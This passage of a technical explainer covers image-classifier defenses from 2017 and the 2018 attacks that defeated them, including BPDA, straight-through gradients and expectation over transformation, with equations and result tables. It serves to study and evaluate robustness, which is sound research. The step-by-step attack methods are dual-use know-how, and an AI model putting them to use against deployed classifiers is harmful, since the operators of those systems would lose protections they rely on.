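| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

Under the vanilla attack, the two iterative methods barely reduced the defended network's accuracy. On DeepFool images it was a point higher than the 97.3% on clean ones. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie just across a class boundary, and a small disturbance is usually enough to bring them back. An attacker who knew about the layers and prepared for one resizing and padding pattern did hardly any better.

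The accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 fell from 97.4% to 62.9% when the Carlini-Wagner attack was prepared for 21 patterns. Larger perturbations may also have contributed, since this attack has no fixed budget and fooling the network under 21 patterns probably takes a bigger change than fooling it under one. The attack still worked much better on the patterns it was prepared for. The network was right only 0.6% of the time on those, counting each image under each pattern separately, compared with 62.9% when the defense drew its own patterns.

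This gap may exist because the attack had fitted its perturbations to 21 particular arrangements of the pixels, or because the random layers make the attacker's problem hard. Athalye and colleagues took the first view, and when they averaged over random draws instead, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

The FGSM results already suggested this. With a budget of 10, FGSM left Inception-v3 with 30.4% accuracy on the 21 prepared patterns and 32.8% on random ones. The random layers thus added about two points, and 32.8% is almost exactly what the undefended network scored against ordinary FGSM. A single step along the combined gradient of 21 patterns worked nearly as well on patterns not used in the attack, so the gradients for different patterns have a good deal in common. Xie and colleagues read the table as evidence that randomization helps even against a very strong attack. That is fair for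 DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, if an attack on 21 fixed patterns counts as very strong.

Of the four networks, the adversarially trained one did best with the random layers. Its accuracy under the 21-pattern attack was 87.9% for FGSM with a budget of 10, 93.5% for DeepFool and 86.1% for Carlini-Wagner. Against FGSM, it still scored 86.6% on the 21 patterns used to build the attack, so nearly all the resistance came from its training. Against Carlini-Wagner, it scored only 5.8% on those patterns, so the resistance came almost entirely from the random choice of pattern.

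### Moving the image by one pixel

Xie and colleagues then tested padding and resizing separately, with almost all the randomness removed. For the padding test, they resized the 500 images to 330 by 330 pixels, which left only four possible positions on the 331 by 331 canvas, one in each corner. The attacker prepared for three of these positions, and the network then classified the image in the fourth, at the bottom right.

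DeepFool's perturbations almost never carried over to the fourth position. Inception-v3's accuracy was 0.9% on the three prepared positions and 97.2% on the fourth. Against Carlini-Wagner, its accuracy was 0.8% on the prepared positions and 70.2% on the fourth. FGSM with a budget of 10 carried over well, with accuracy of 34.5% on the prepared positions and 38.8% on the fourth.

In the resizing test, the attacker designed the attack for the image at 330 by 330 pixels, but the network received it at 331 by 331. Accuracy on Inception-v3 rose from 2.6% to 99.4% against DeepFool and from 2.6% to 97.8% against Carlini-Wagner. It rose from 36.4% to 51.0% against FGSM with a maximum perturbation of 10.

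These results are striking because a person could not see a one-pixel shift. They show that the iterative attacks of the time relied on exact pixel positions. A likely reason is that these networks shrink their internal representation several times by keeping only every second position, so a one-pixel shift changes which values they keep. An attack fitted to one set of positions need not work on another.

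But neither test had any randomness in it, so Xie and colleagues ran the defended network only once in the padding test. An attacker who added the fourth position to the other three would have been attacking the exact network that classified the images. For at least 97% of the images, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had each already found a single perturbation that fooled Inception-v3 in all three prepared positions, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the fourth would have been harder. The tests explain why the defense works against attackers who ignore the shift, but they are much weaker evidence about attackers who plan for it.

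### Why they did not attack all the patterns

Xie and colleagues decided against the obvious next test, an attack on the full set of 12,528 patterns, arguing that it would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. Athalye and colleagues later quoted this passage back at them. Xie and colleagues doubted convergence because the optimizer might never find one small perturbation that worked on thousands of different versions of the image.

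Their objection about computation was reasonable for the most literal form of the attack. Each step would need a run of backpropagation for every pattern, about 600 times as much computation as the attack on 21 patterns. They had already cut their test set to a tenth of its size because the attack on 21 patterns took so much computation.

But an attacker needs only the average gradient over the patterns the defense is likely to draw, and a modest random sample gives a usable estimate of it. Taking a new sample at every step also keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a fixed set of patterns. As with TVM and quilting, the number of patterns is therefore a weak guide to security.

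### The competition

By the time the paper appeared, the defense had already done well in a public contest. In May 2017, Google Brain announced a competition on adversarial attacks and defenses for that year's NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin and colleagues organized it so that independent teams would build the attacks. Final entries were due on October 1. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses, each in its own track.

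Every entry was a program that the organizers ran themselves on 5,000 new ImageNet-style images, which they had collected and kept secret. For each batch of 100 images, they drew a random L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, passed it to each attack program, and gave the program 500 seconds to alter the batch. They clipped any pixel change that exceeded the budget. They then ran each defense on the images from all the attacks. A defense earned a point for every correct label, and the organizers scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1.

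An attack program therefore produced one altered copy of each image, which went to all 107 defenses. Adaptive attacks were impossible because the program could not query any defense and its designer did not know which defenses it would face. The best available strategy was to build images that fooled many known networks at once and hope that they would also fool the defenses. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a proposal for the following year's competition that Kurakin co-wrote, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that defending against such generic attacks is much simpler than resisting attacks on a specific model. They redesigned the contest so that attacks could query each model a limited number of times.

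Xie and colleagues, competing as team iyswim, put the random layers in front of the public Inception-ResNet-v2 that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. They changed the version in their paper by drawing sizes only from 310 to 330, which leaves 3,794 patterns, flipping the image left to right half the time, and averaging the network's predictions over 30 random patterns per image.

The entry scored 0.924 and came second out of 107. The same network without the random layers, one of the organizers' baselines, scored 0.773 and came 56th.

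Averaging makes the defense slower and less random. This entry took a median of 126 seconds per batch on the organizers' machines, compared with 17 for the bare network, so the claim that the defense adds almost no computation holds only for a single pattern. The mean of 30 predictions also varies much less from run to run than one prediction does, so an attacker who knew about the layers would have faced a nearly deterministic defense.

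Xie and colleagues regarded their result as a defense against white-box attack, because the network was public and, according to their slides, almost all the top attack teams took it into account. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that they entered this network in the first development round, where it came first of 70 entries with a score of 95.3%. They then released it, which let other teams attack it directly, and a majority of the final submissions built on it.

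So the attackers knew the network but did not know about the random resizing and padding during the competition, as the team's own account, included by Kurakin and colleagues, confirms. In the paper's terms, the competition was a large vanilla attack. The entry's success fits the paper's vanilla results well, but it does not show how the defense performs against the 21-pattern attack or anything stronger.

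The score also depends on which attacks went into the average. The raw totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks counted, and these ranged from strong to weak. Many were targeted attacks, which transferred poorly, and a defense scored a point whenever it gave the true label. The images were also easy to classify. The network of Tramèr and colleagues got 97.9% of the clean ones right, compared with about 80% on the ordinary ImageNet test set.

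Strong attacks reduced the defense's accuracy far below its average. A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks, and its untargeted entry used an iterative method that attacked eight networks at once, including the public one. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a later paper in which the first author's group made random resizing and padding part of an attack, reports that the Tsinghua entry fooled the public network on 93.0% of images and the second-place defense on 43.2%. That is a large benefit, but the defense still failed often. Against the attack that hurt it most, the defense classified only 25.2% of images correctly.

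Other ways of altering the image also did well. The Tsinghua team also won the defense track, scoring 0.953 with a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise. The third-place entry combined JPEG compression with rotation, shifting and zooming. The fourth, by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, passed the image through a 2 by 2 median filter and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. It scored 0.912, about one point below random resizing, but its worst result against any attack was better, at 29.2%. Since the median filter is not random, the competition gives little reason to think that random resizing did well because of its randomness. The comparison is imperfect because Berdibekov used several networks and Xie and colleagues used one. But against attackers who cannot anticipate the preprocessing, a fixed change may work almost as well as a random one.

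Rafael Moraes's defense finished 24th but had the best worst-case accuracy of any entry, classifying at least 53.6% of images correctly against every attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as randomly perturbing images before passing them to their public network. This result favors randomness, though the rules hid the defense from the attackers.

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, had already used random transformations to help an untargeted attack transfer to unknown networks. At each step, the attack applied a few small random distortions to the image, such as slight rotations and changes of scale, computed the gradient for each, and moved along the average gradient. Huang left the distortions out of the targeted attack because they severely reduced its success even against networks whose weights were known. The untargeted attack fooled every defense used in the scoring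 on at least 34.1% of images, the highest minimum of any attack in the competition.

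## How the February 2018 attack obtains a usable gradient

An attacker who has the network's weights can backpropagate as far as the transformed image $z=g(x)$, but needs the gradient with respect to the original image $x$. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x), y) = J_g(x)^{\top} c, \qquad c = \nabla_z\, \ell(z, y)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $c$ is the network's own gradient at the transformed image, and $J_g(x)$, the Jacobian of the defense, records how fast each output pixel changes with each input pixel. Guo and colleagues relied on $J_g$ being hard to obtain, and Xie and colleagues on it being different every time. Athalye and colleagues worked around both problems. They otherwise used standard attacks, PGD for L-infinity budgets and a version of the Carlini-Wagner optimization for L2, and ran them for 100 to 10,000 steps.

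### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers already used "gradient masking" for defenses that leave an attacker without a useful gradient. Training can cause this, for instance when a network learns gradients that point in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable. With such a defense, adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but the attacker can no longer find them in the usual way.

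Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding a pixel value or picking a patch from a list. They can also come from numerical instability or from a function that is differentiable but so jagged that its gradient is a poor guide to where the loss rises a little farther away. Stochastic gradients come from random choices that the defense makes while classifying an image. The gradient for any one draw may be accurate, but the next classification will probably use a different draw. Athalye and colleagues also describe gradients that vanish or explode in very long computations, which they found mainly in defenses that run a neural network many times.

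*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several signs that a defense has obfuscated gradients. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, its search has gone wrong. White-box attacks should never be weaker than black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can run a black-box attack too. With no limit on the perturbation, every classifier should fail, because the attacker can replace the whole image. A larger perturbation budget should also help the attacker. Finally, if 100,000 random guesses within the budget turn up an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed, the gradient was of little use.

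The February 2018 paper also studied thermometer encoding, which had 80% accuracy in its designers' white-box tests but only 67% against images made for another network. The TVM results of Guo and colleagues look similar, because single-step FGSM did more damage than any iterative attack, but the attacks in that experiment left out the transformation.

### Treating the defense as if it did nothing

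The simplest answer to a missing Jacobian is to pretend that the defense returns its input unchanged. $J_g$ would then be the identity matrix, and the gradient would simply be $c$. So the attacker runs the real defense on the image, gives the result to the network, backpropagates as far as the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the pixels of the original:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x), y)\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_z\, \ell(z, y)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

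The attack uses the straight-through approximation, which replaces the derivative of the defense's preprocessing step $g$ with the derivative of the identity function. Athalye and colleagues justify this by noting that denoising defenses are built so that $g(x)\approx x$. From this they conclude that the derivative of $g$ is close to 1.

That last step does not strictly follow. A staircase can stay close to a ramp everywhere and still have a slope of zero at almost every point. The argument works better for larger changes. Suppose $g(x)$ is never farther than some distance $\rho$ from $x$. If the attacker changes the image by $\delta$, the change in the transformed image can differ from $\delta$ by at most $2\rho$:

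$$\big\|\,[g(x+\delta)-g(x)]-\delta\,\big\|_2 \le 2\rho$$

The defense's output may therefore not respond to small changes, but if a change is much larger than $2\rho$, the output has to move in roughly the same direction. The straight-through gradient may poorly predict the effect of the next small step and still roughly predict the combined effect of many steps. Quilting produces rough-looking images, so $\rho$ is probably large compared with the attacker's budget, and this bound is not enough to explain why the approximation works there.

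The approximation also works only if the defense leaves pixels in place. If a defense turned every picture upside down, the attacker would apply each entry of $c$ to the wrong pixel.

The method comes from research on training neural networks with units that output only 0 or 1. The derivative of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient for the weights before it. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton proposed backpropagating through the threshold as if it were the identity function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named this the straight-through estimator and tested it against other approaches. They pointed out that it is biased, meaning that its average over many random draws is not the true gradient. It has the right sign with a single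 layer of such units, but this is not guaranteed with more layers. It still had the lowest test error in their experiment on MNIST digits, 1.39% compared with 1.60% for the next best method.

The name now has two meanings. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some researchers use it for replacing a function's derivative with a constant, and others for a more principled estimator designed for random binary units. The literature on adversarial attacks uses it in the first sense.

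How well the identity works depends on what it replaces. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), networks that used the identity in their hidden layer never got much above 93% test accuracy, while networks that used a different estimator there reached more than 98%. But an attacker has an easier task than someone training a network, who has to find weights that work for every image. The attacker only has to push one image across one class boundary, and can take as many steps as necessary.

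### A one-pixel version of quilting

Quilting is the clearest example of a defense whose gradient exists but is useless to an attacker. In a simplified example, an image has a single pixel and the database holds three clean patches with the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With $K=1$, the defense replaces the pixel with the nearest patch. An input of 0.60 becomes 0.5, as does every other input between 0.35 and 0.65. Small changes to the input therefore leave the output unchanged, so the true gradient is exactly zero and an attack that relied on it would never move the input from 0.60.

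With the straight-through approximation, the attacker looks at the network's gradient at 0.5, the value that the network receives. Suppose the loss rises there as the pixel gets brighter. The attack then raises the input by 0.02 at each step:

| Step | Input | Distance to 0.5 | Distance to 0.8 | Network receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
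| 2 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.8 |

For the first two steps, the network keeps receiving 0.5, so its gradient stays the same and each step goes in the same direction. At the third step, the nearest patch changes, and the value the network receives jumps by 0.3, although the attacker has changed the input by only 0.06.

The network received only clean values in this example, as Guo and colleagues intended. But the attacker can steer the defense toward a selection of clean patches that the network misclassifies.

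A real patch has 75 numbers and the database holds a million patches, so it is less obvious that the attack will steer toward harmful ones. A short calculation shows why it tends to. Suppose the defense currently replaces the input patch $x$ with the database patch $a$, and let $b$ be any other patch in the database. Using $b$ in place of $a$ would change the loss by about $c\cdot(b-a)$. If the attacker moves the input patch by a small multiple $\eta$ of $c$, the comparison between the two distances changes like this:

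$$\|x+\eta c-b\|^2-\|x+\eta c-a\|^2 \;=\; \|x-b\|^2-\|x-a\|^2 \;-\; 2\eta\, c\cdot(b-a)$$

Each step therefore brings $b$ closer, relative to $a$, in proportion to the amount by which $b$ would raise the loss. Patches move up the list of neighbors if they would raise the loss and down if they would lower it. In the one-pixel example, with $c=1$ and $\eta=0.02$, the left-hand side starts at $0.04-0.01=0.03$. Each step reduces it by $2\times0.02\times0.3=0.012$, so it becomes negative at the third step, when the patch changes.

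The calculation estimates the effect of a large jump from the slope at one point, so a swap may lower the loss instead of raising it. It also leaves out the overlaps between patches and the graph cuts that join them. PGD uses only the sign of each entry of $c$, which distorts the direction somewhat. Some patches also take more steps to change than others. In the example, the attacker would have needed eight steps with an input of 0.50. But a photograph has 5,329 patches, and the attacker can change whichever ones lie near a boundary.

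### Why the real defense still runs forward

The identity is not always a sensible substitute. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that mark which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity would return one number instead of ten, so its output would have the wrong shape.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the general method. The attacker finds the step in the classifier that has no usable derivative, chooses a differentiable function that behaves similarly, and uses its derivative when backpropagating. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt jump at each threshold with a gradual ramp. The straight-through approximation is the special case in which the substitute is the identity function. Later attackers have also trained neural networks as substitutes.

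The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass and replaces it with the identity function only on the backward pass. If the identity replaced the defense on both passes, the attack would target the undefended network. Guo and colleagues had already run that attack in their last experiment, and many of the resulting images stopped working after TVM or quilting.

In the one-pixel example, suppose the bare network would misclassify a value of 0.62. An attacker who ran only the bare network would stop there and count the attack as a success, but the defense would still turn 0.62 into 0.5, and the network would classify the image correctly. An attacker who runs the real defense sees that the image has not worked yet and continues. A somewhat inaccurate gradient makes each step less efficient, which the attacker can make up for with more steps, but more steps do not help when the forward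 pass is inaccurate, because the attacker is then solving a different problem.

When Athalye and colleagues replaced the layer on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed against PixelDefend, a defense that rebuilds each image with a generative model. They add that BPDA can help when a network is differentiable but its true gradient is not useful.

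### Averaging over the random draws

Random defenses need a different solution, which came from work on physical objects. An adversarial image often stops working if someone prints it and photographs it from another angle, because the camera never captures exactly the pixels that the attacker designed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put this variation into the attack itself. They chose a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and lighting, and camera noise, and searched for an input that would fool the network on average over all of them:

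$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses an objective with two terms. The first is the log probability that the network gives the chosen wrong label, averaged over random transformations. The second penalizes differences that a viewer would see after the transformation.

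They tested it on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern designed to make an ImageNet network classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the network labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and correctly labeled it a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso worked less well, with 59 espresso labels, 31 other wrong labels and 10 correct ones. Because a turtle can be photographed from infinitely many angles, the attack used batches of 40 simulated views and replaced some of them at every step.

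Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives a smaller example that anyone can run. A perturbation of at most 2/255 per pixel makes a network label a photograph of a cat "guacamole", but the effect disappears when the picture is rotated by 22.5 degrees. Averaging over ten random rotations at each step produces an image that keeps the label at any angle up to 45 degrees in either direction, with a perturbation limit four times as large, 8/255. This is consistent with what Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues remark, that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Randomness can therefore make an attack need a larger perturbation even when it doesn't stop the attack.

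EOT depends on a simple fact about derivatives. Suppose a defense chooses among a finite number of patterns $t$ with probabilities $p_t$. The average loss is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives:

$$\nabla_x \sum_t p_t\, \ell(t(x), y) \;=\; \sum_t p_t\, \nabla_x \ell(t(x), y)$$

The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient, provided the probabilities $p_t$ don't depend on the image. Resizing and padding meet this condition because the defense draws the size and position independently of the image. The same rule holds under mild conditions for continuous distributions, such as those over rotation angles, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. In practice, the attacker estimates the expected gradient by averaging the gradients from a few random draws.

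Averaging the gradient over random draws makes its sign more reliable. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed over the draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. Because the mean is positive, the attacker should make the pixel brighter. The gradient from a single draw is positive about 58% of the time. The average of 30 draws has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{30}\approx0.91$ and is positive about 86% of the time. Errors also tend to cancel over many steps, and researchers later disagreed about how much averaging an attacker needs within each step.

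Averaging gradients gives each step of an attack a better direction, whereas averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a defense that blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's outputs. Its designers had attacked it by building several perturbations separately and averaging them, which left the network with roughly 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead backpropagated through the blending at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the network achieved without the defense.

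### The combined attack

For a defense that is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker uses both methods. Write $g_r$ for the defense under a random draw $r$, which could be a set of dropped pixels or a choice of patches. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, the attack works as follows:

1. Start with $x'=x$, or with a random point inside the budget.
2. Make $k$ new random draws $r_1,\dots,r_k$.
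3. Run the real defense on the current image under each draw, which gives $k$ transformed images $z_i=g_{r_i}(x')$.
4. Give each $z_i$ to the network and backpropagate to get its gradient $c_i=\nabla_z \ell(z,y)$ at $z=z_i$.
5. Carry each $c_i$ back to the original pixels. Use the true derivative of the defense if there is one, and otherwise use the derivative of the substitute. If the substitute is the identity, $c_i$ stays as it is.
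6. Average the $k$ results.
7. Move every pixel of $x'$ by a small step in the direction of the sign of this average, then pull any pixel that has left the budget or the valid range back to its edge.
8. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops improving, then test the image on new draws.

With the identity as the substitute, steps 2 to 7 amount to one formula:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x' + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_z \ell(z,y)\big|_{z=g_{r_i}(x')}\Big)\Big)$$

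For a targeted attack, $y$ is the wrong label the attacker has chosen, and the plus sign becomes a minus because the attacker wants to lower the loss for that label.

BPDA and EOT are easy to combine. Once the attacker fixes a random draw, the defense is a deterministic function, and BPDA can approximate its gradient. EOT then averages these gradients over the draws. Averaging removes only the errors that vary between draws, so if the identity is a poor substitute for the transformation in the same way for every draw, using more draws will not correct the gradient.

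EOT alone cannot obtain a usable gradient through quilting. With $K=2$ in the one-pixel example, an input of 0.60 becomes 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability. Neither value changes when the input moves slightly, so the gradient is zero for every draw and the average gradient is also zero.

In other cases, the average loss has a slope, but averaging the gradients of individual draws does not give that slope, because gradient and expectation cannot always be exchanged when a function has jumps. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives the example of a function equal to $-\theta^2/2$, plus 1 whenever $\theta$ plus standard normal noise is at least zero. At $\theta=0$, the gradient is zero for almost every draw of the noise, but the average of the function rises at a rate of about 0.4, because increasing $\theta$ makes the extra 1 more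 likely. The attacker therefore has to deal with the jumps inside each draw before averaging.

ME-Net, a 2019 defense that closely resembles TVM, also drops random pixels and rebuilds the image, but uses matrix completion. Its original evaluation used BPDA and restarted the attack several times to handle the randomness, which doesn't help much if the gradient at every step is noisy. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack on CIFAR-10, and the network kept 35% accuracy. When they also averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

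The identity was a poor substitute for ME-Net's preprocessing. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of ME-Net's rebuilding methods returned almost the same image it was given, with the dropped pixels still missing, so its output was not close to the original picture. They then used the true derivative of the pixel dropping and kept the identity only for the rebuilding step, but this attack did slightly worse. The remaining accuracy seems to have come mostly from the network itself, since they could not get the network below 10% accuracy even without the preprocessing.

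### Which defense needs which method

Applied to the five transformations of Guo and colleagues and to random resizing and padding, the methods divide up like this:

| Defense | Usable derivative? | Random? | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Yes | Yes | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | No | No | Straight-through approximation |
| JPEG compression | No | No | Straight-through approximation |
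| TVM | Not in practice | Yes | Both |
| Image quilting | No | Yes | Both |
| Random resizing and padding | Yes | Yes | EOT |

Bit-depth reduction is like the one-pixel quilting example with a database of eight values, and the straight-through approximation works for the same reason.

Resizing and padding are easy to differentiate because, once the defense has randomly chosen a size and position, every pixel on the canvas is either zero or a weighted sum of a few input pixels. If a canvas pixel is 0.6 times pixel A plus 0.4 times pixel B, and the network's gradient there is 5, backpropagation adds 3 to the gradient of A and 2 to the gradient of B. The attack on the turtle used the same property, since each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern, plus a constant. Using the identity for the backward pass would be a poor choice here, because the canvas is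 larger than the image and a pixel can end up 25 columns from where it started.

Athalye and colleagues describe TVM as non-differentiable, which is true only in practice. In the earlier five-pixel row, with the second pixel dropped, the three left outputs each equal the average of the first and third inputs plus a constant. Suppose the network's gradient with respect to these three outputs is $(3, 1, 2)$. Raising the first input by a small amount raises all three outputs by half as much, so its true gradient is $(3+1+2)/2=3$. The third input also has a gradient of 3, and the dropped pixel has a gradient of 0. The straight-through approximation gives $(3,1,2)$, which has the right sign for the first and third pixels.

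The straight-through approximation does less well when the gradient has opposite signs at neighboring pixels. If the network's gradient is $(3,1,-2)$, the true gradient is $(1,0,1)$, but the approximation raises the first pixel and lowers the third. With equal steps, the average of these two pixels stays the same and the rebuilt row does not change. Because the approximation leaves out the smoothing, an attacker who relies on it uses part of the perturbation budget on fine patterns that TVM erases. The exact derivative would avoid this waste, but it takes far more computation.

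Yeh, Hu and colleagues later showed in *Total Variation Optimization Layers for Computer Vision* (2022) that the exact derivative can be computed. They wanted to use total variation minimization as a trainable layer in a network, which requires backpropagating through it. For a single row of pixels, the Jacobian has an explicit formula and averages the incoming gradient over each flat stretch, as in the example above. For whole images, they alternated between rows and columns three or four times.

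The difficulty was speed, since an existing general-purpose solver that supports backpropagation took about 31 seconds for a forward and a backward pass on one test batch. Yeh and colleagues wrote 21 custom GPU routines that cut this to about 17 milliseconds. Their version has no random pixel dropping and measures total variation slightly differently, so an attacker could not use it against the 2017 defense without changes. Still, it suggests that the protection Guo and colleagues expected from TVM depended on how much effort an attacker would put into computing the gradient.

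The straight-through approximation is very easy to implement. *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes a software library for testing defenses that includes a wrapper that runs a defense normally and replaces its backward pass with the identity, in one line of code. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a similar library with a wrapper that averages predictions and gradients over random transformations.

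Attackers still use the approximation when computing the exact gradient takes too much time or memory. Some recent defenses clean images with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in many small steps. To attack one of them, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) combines EOT with the identity substitute, because backpropagating through the whole model takes too much time and memory. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) attacks its own iterative defense in two ways. The stronger attack backpropagates through every iteration, and the other uses BPDA, which takes less compute. Even the stronger attack uses the straight-through approximation for clipping values to a range and taking a sign, two operations inside the loop that have no useful derivative.

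## What the attack did to each defense, and whether it tested what had been claimed

Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 images chosen at random from the ImageNet test set, using Inception-v3, which labels 78.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly. For each image they picked a wrong label at random and searched for a perturbation that produced it. They reported how often this worked and how many images the network still classified correctly.

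### Total variation minimization and quilting

The best transformations had kept accuracy above 60% under the original attacks at a normalized L2-dissimilarity of 0.01, and Athalye and colleagues first got similar results with Inception-v3. They then attacked TVM and quilting with the straight-through approximation, averaging gradients over random draws. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every image received the label the attacker had chosen. The perturbations were no larger than 0.01, the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered and a sixth of the 0.06 in their tables.

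Athalye and colleagues give the 0% figure for "the strongest defense" of the five transformations without naming it, so the other four presumably did no better. They attacked each transformation separately and did not try the combination of cropping, TVM and quilting, reasoning that combined defenses are usually not much stronger than the best one alone. They also do not mention retraining Inception-v3 on transformed images, which Guo and colleagues had found very helpful. The same attack should work on a retrained network if the attacker has its weights, but the 2018 result does not show this directly.

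The size of the perturbation needs a correction. The results table in the 2018 paper lists an L2 distortion of 0.005, while the text says 0.05. Both are root-mean-square changes, roughly the typical change to one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The text also gives the normalized value of 0.01, which makes it possible to work out which number is right:

$$\text{normalized L2-dissimilarity} = \frac{\text{root-mean-square change}}{\text{root-mean-square pixel value of the image}}$$

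The figure of 0.05 is almost certainly a slip for 0.005, which is a little over one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The normalized value is the change divided by the image's root-mean-square pixel value, which cannot exceed 1 because no pixel value does. A change of 0.05 would therefore give a normalized value of at least 0.05, but the reported value is 0.01. For a typical photograph, with a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.5, a change of 0.005 gives 0.01, while a change of 0.05 would give 0.1, more than Guo and colleagues ever allowed.

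### Random resizing and padding

The attack on Xie and colleagues' defense averaged gradients over new random sizes and positions. Athalye and colleagues counted the attack as successful on an image only if the network misclassified it 10 times out of 10, with a new random draw each time. Even under this rule, the targeted attack succeeded on every image, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

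The 32.8% accuracy was measured against one-step FGSM prepared for 21 patterns, with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.039. The 2018 attack reduced accuracy to zero with a smaller perturbation. The two figures come from different sets of images, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

Under the 10-out-of-10 rule, the attack fails on an image if the network recovers the correct label on even one of ten draws. If the random layers gave the network a 5% chance of doing so on each draw, an adversarial image would fool it on all ten only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and the attack would fail on roughly 400 of the 1,000 images. An accuracy of 0.0% therefore means that the network was wrong on essentially all 10,000 draws.

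The 10-out-of-10 rule made more difference for another random defense, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons inside the network. Averaging the gradient over ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same budget, but under the rule Athalye and colleagues report only that accuracy was below 10%.

### The other defenses of 2018

Both 2017 papers appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine accepted defenses that claimed to resist white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Only four, including these two, had complete public code. The table gives the accuracy of each under the new attacks.

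| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (TVM, quilting and others) | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 5% |
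| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 15% |

The first seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count Defense-GAN as partly circumvented and the other six as completely circumvented, although two of those six kept a few percent of their accuracy. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a way of detecting adversarial images, and its proposers stressed that they did not intend it as a defense.

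The new attacks did not substantially lower the accuracy originally reported for either form of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training's 15% is a poor result, but its designers had run a strong attack and claimed only 16%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was the one defense that kept a substantial share of its accuracy without hiding its gradients. Its 47% on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, is hard to compare with the 0% results on ImageNet, which has 1,000, but an ordinary network attacked with the same budget on CIFAR-10 also scores about 0%.

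### Adversarial training since then

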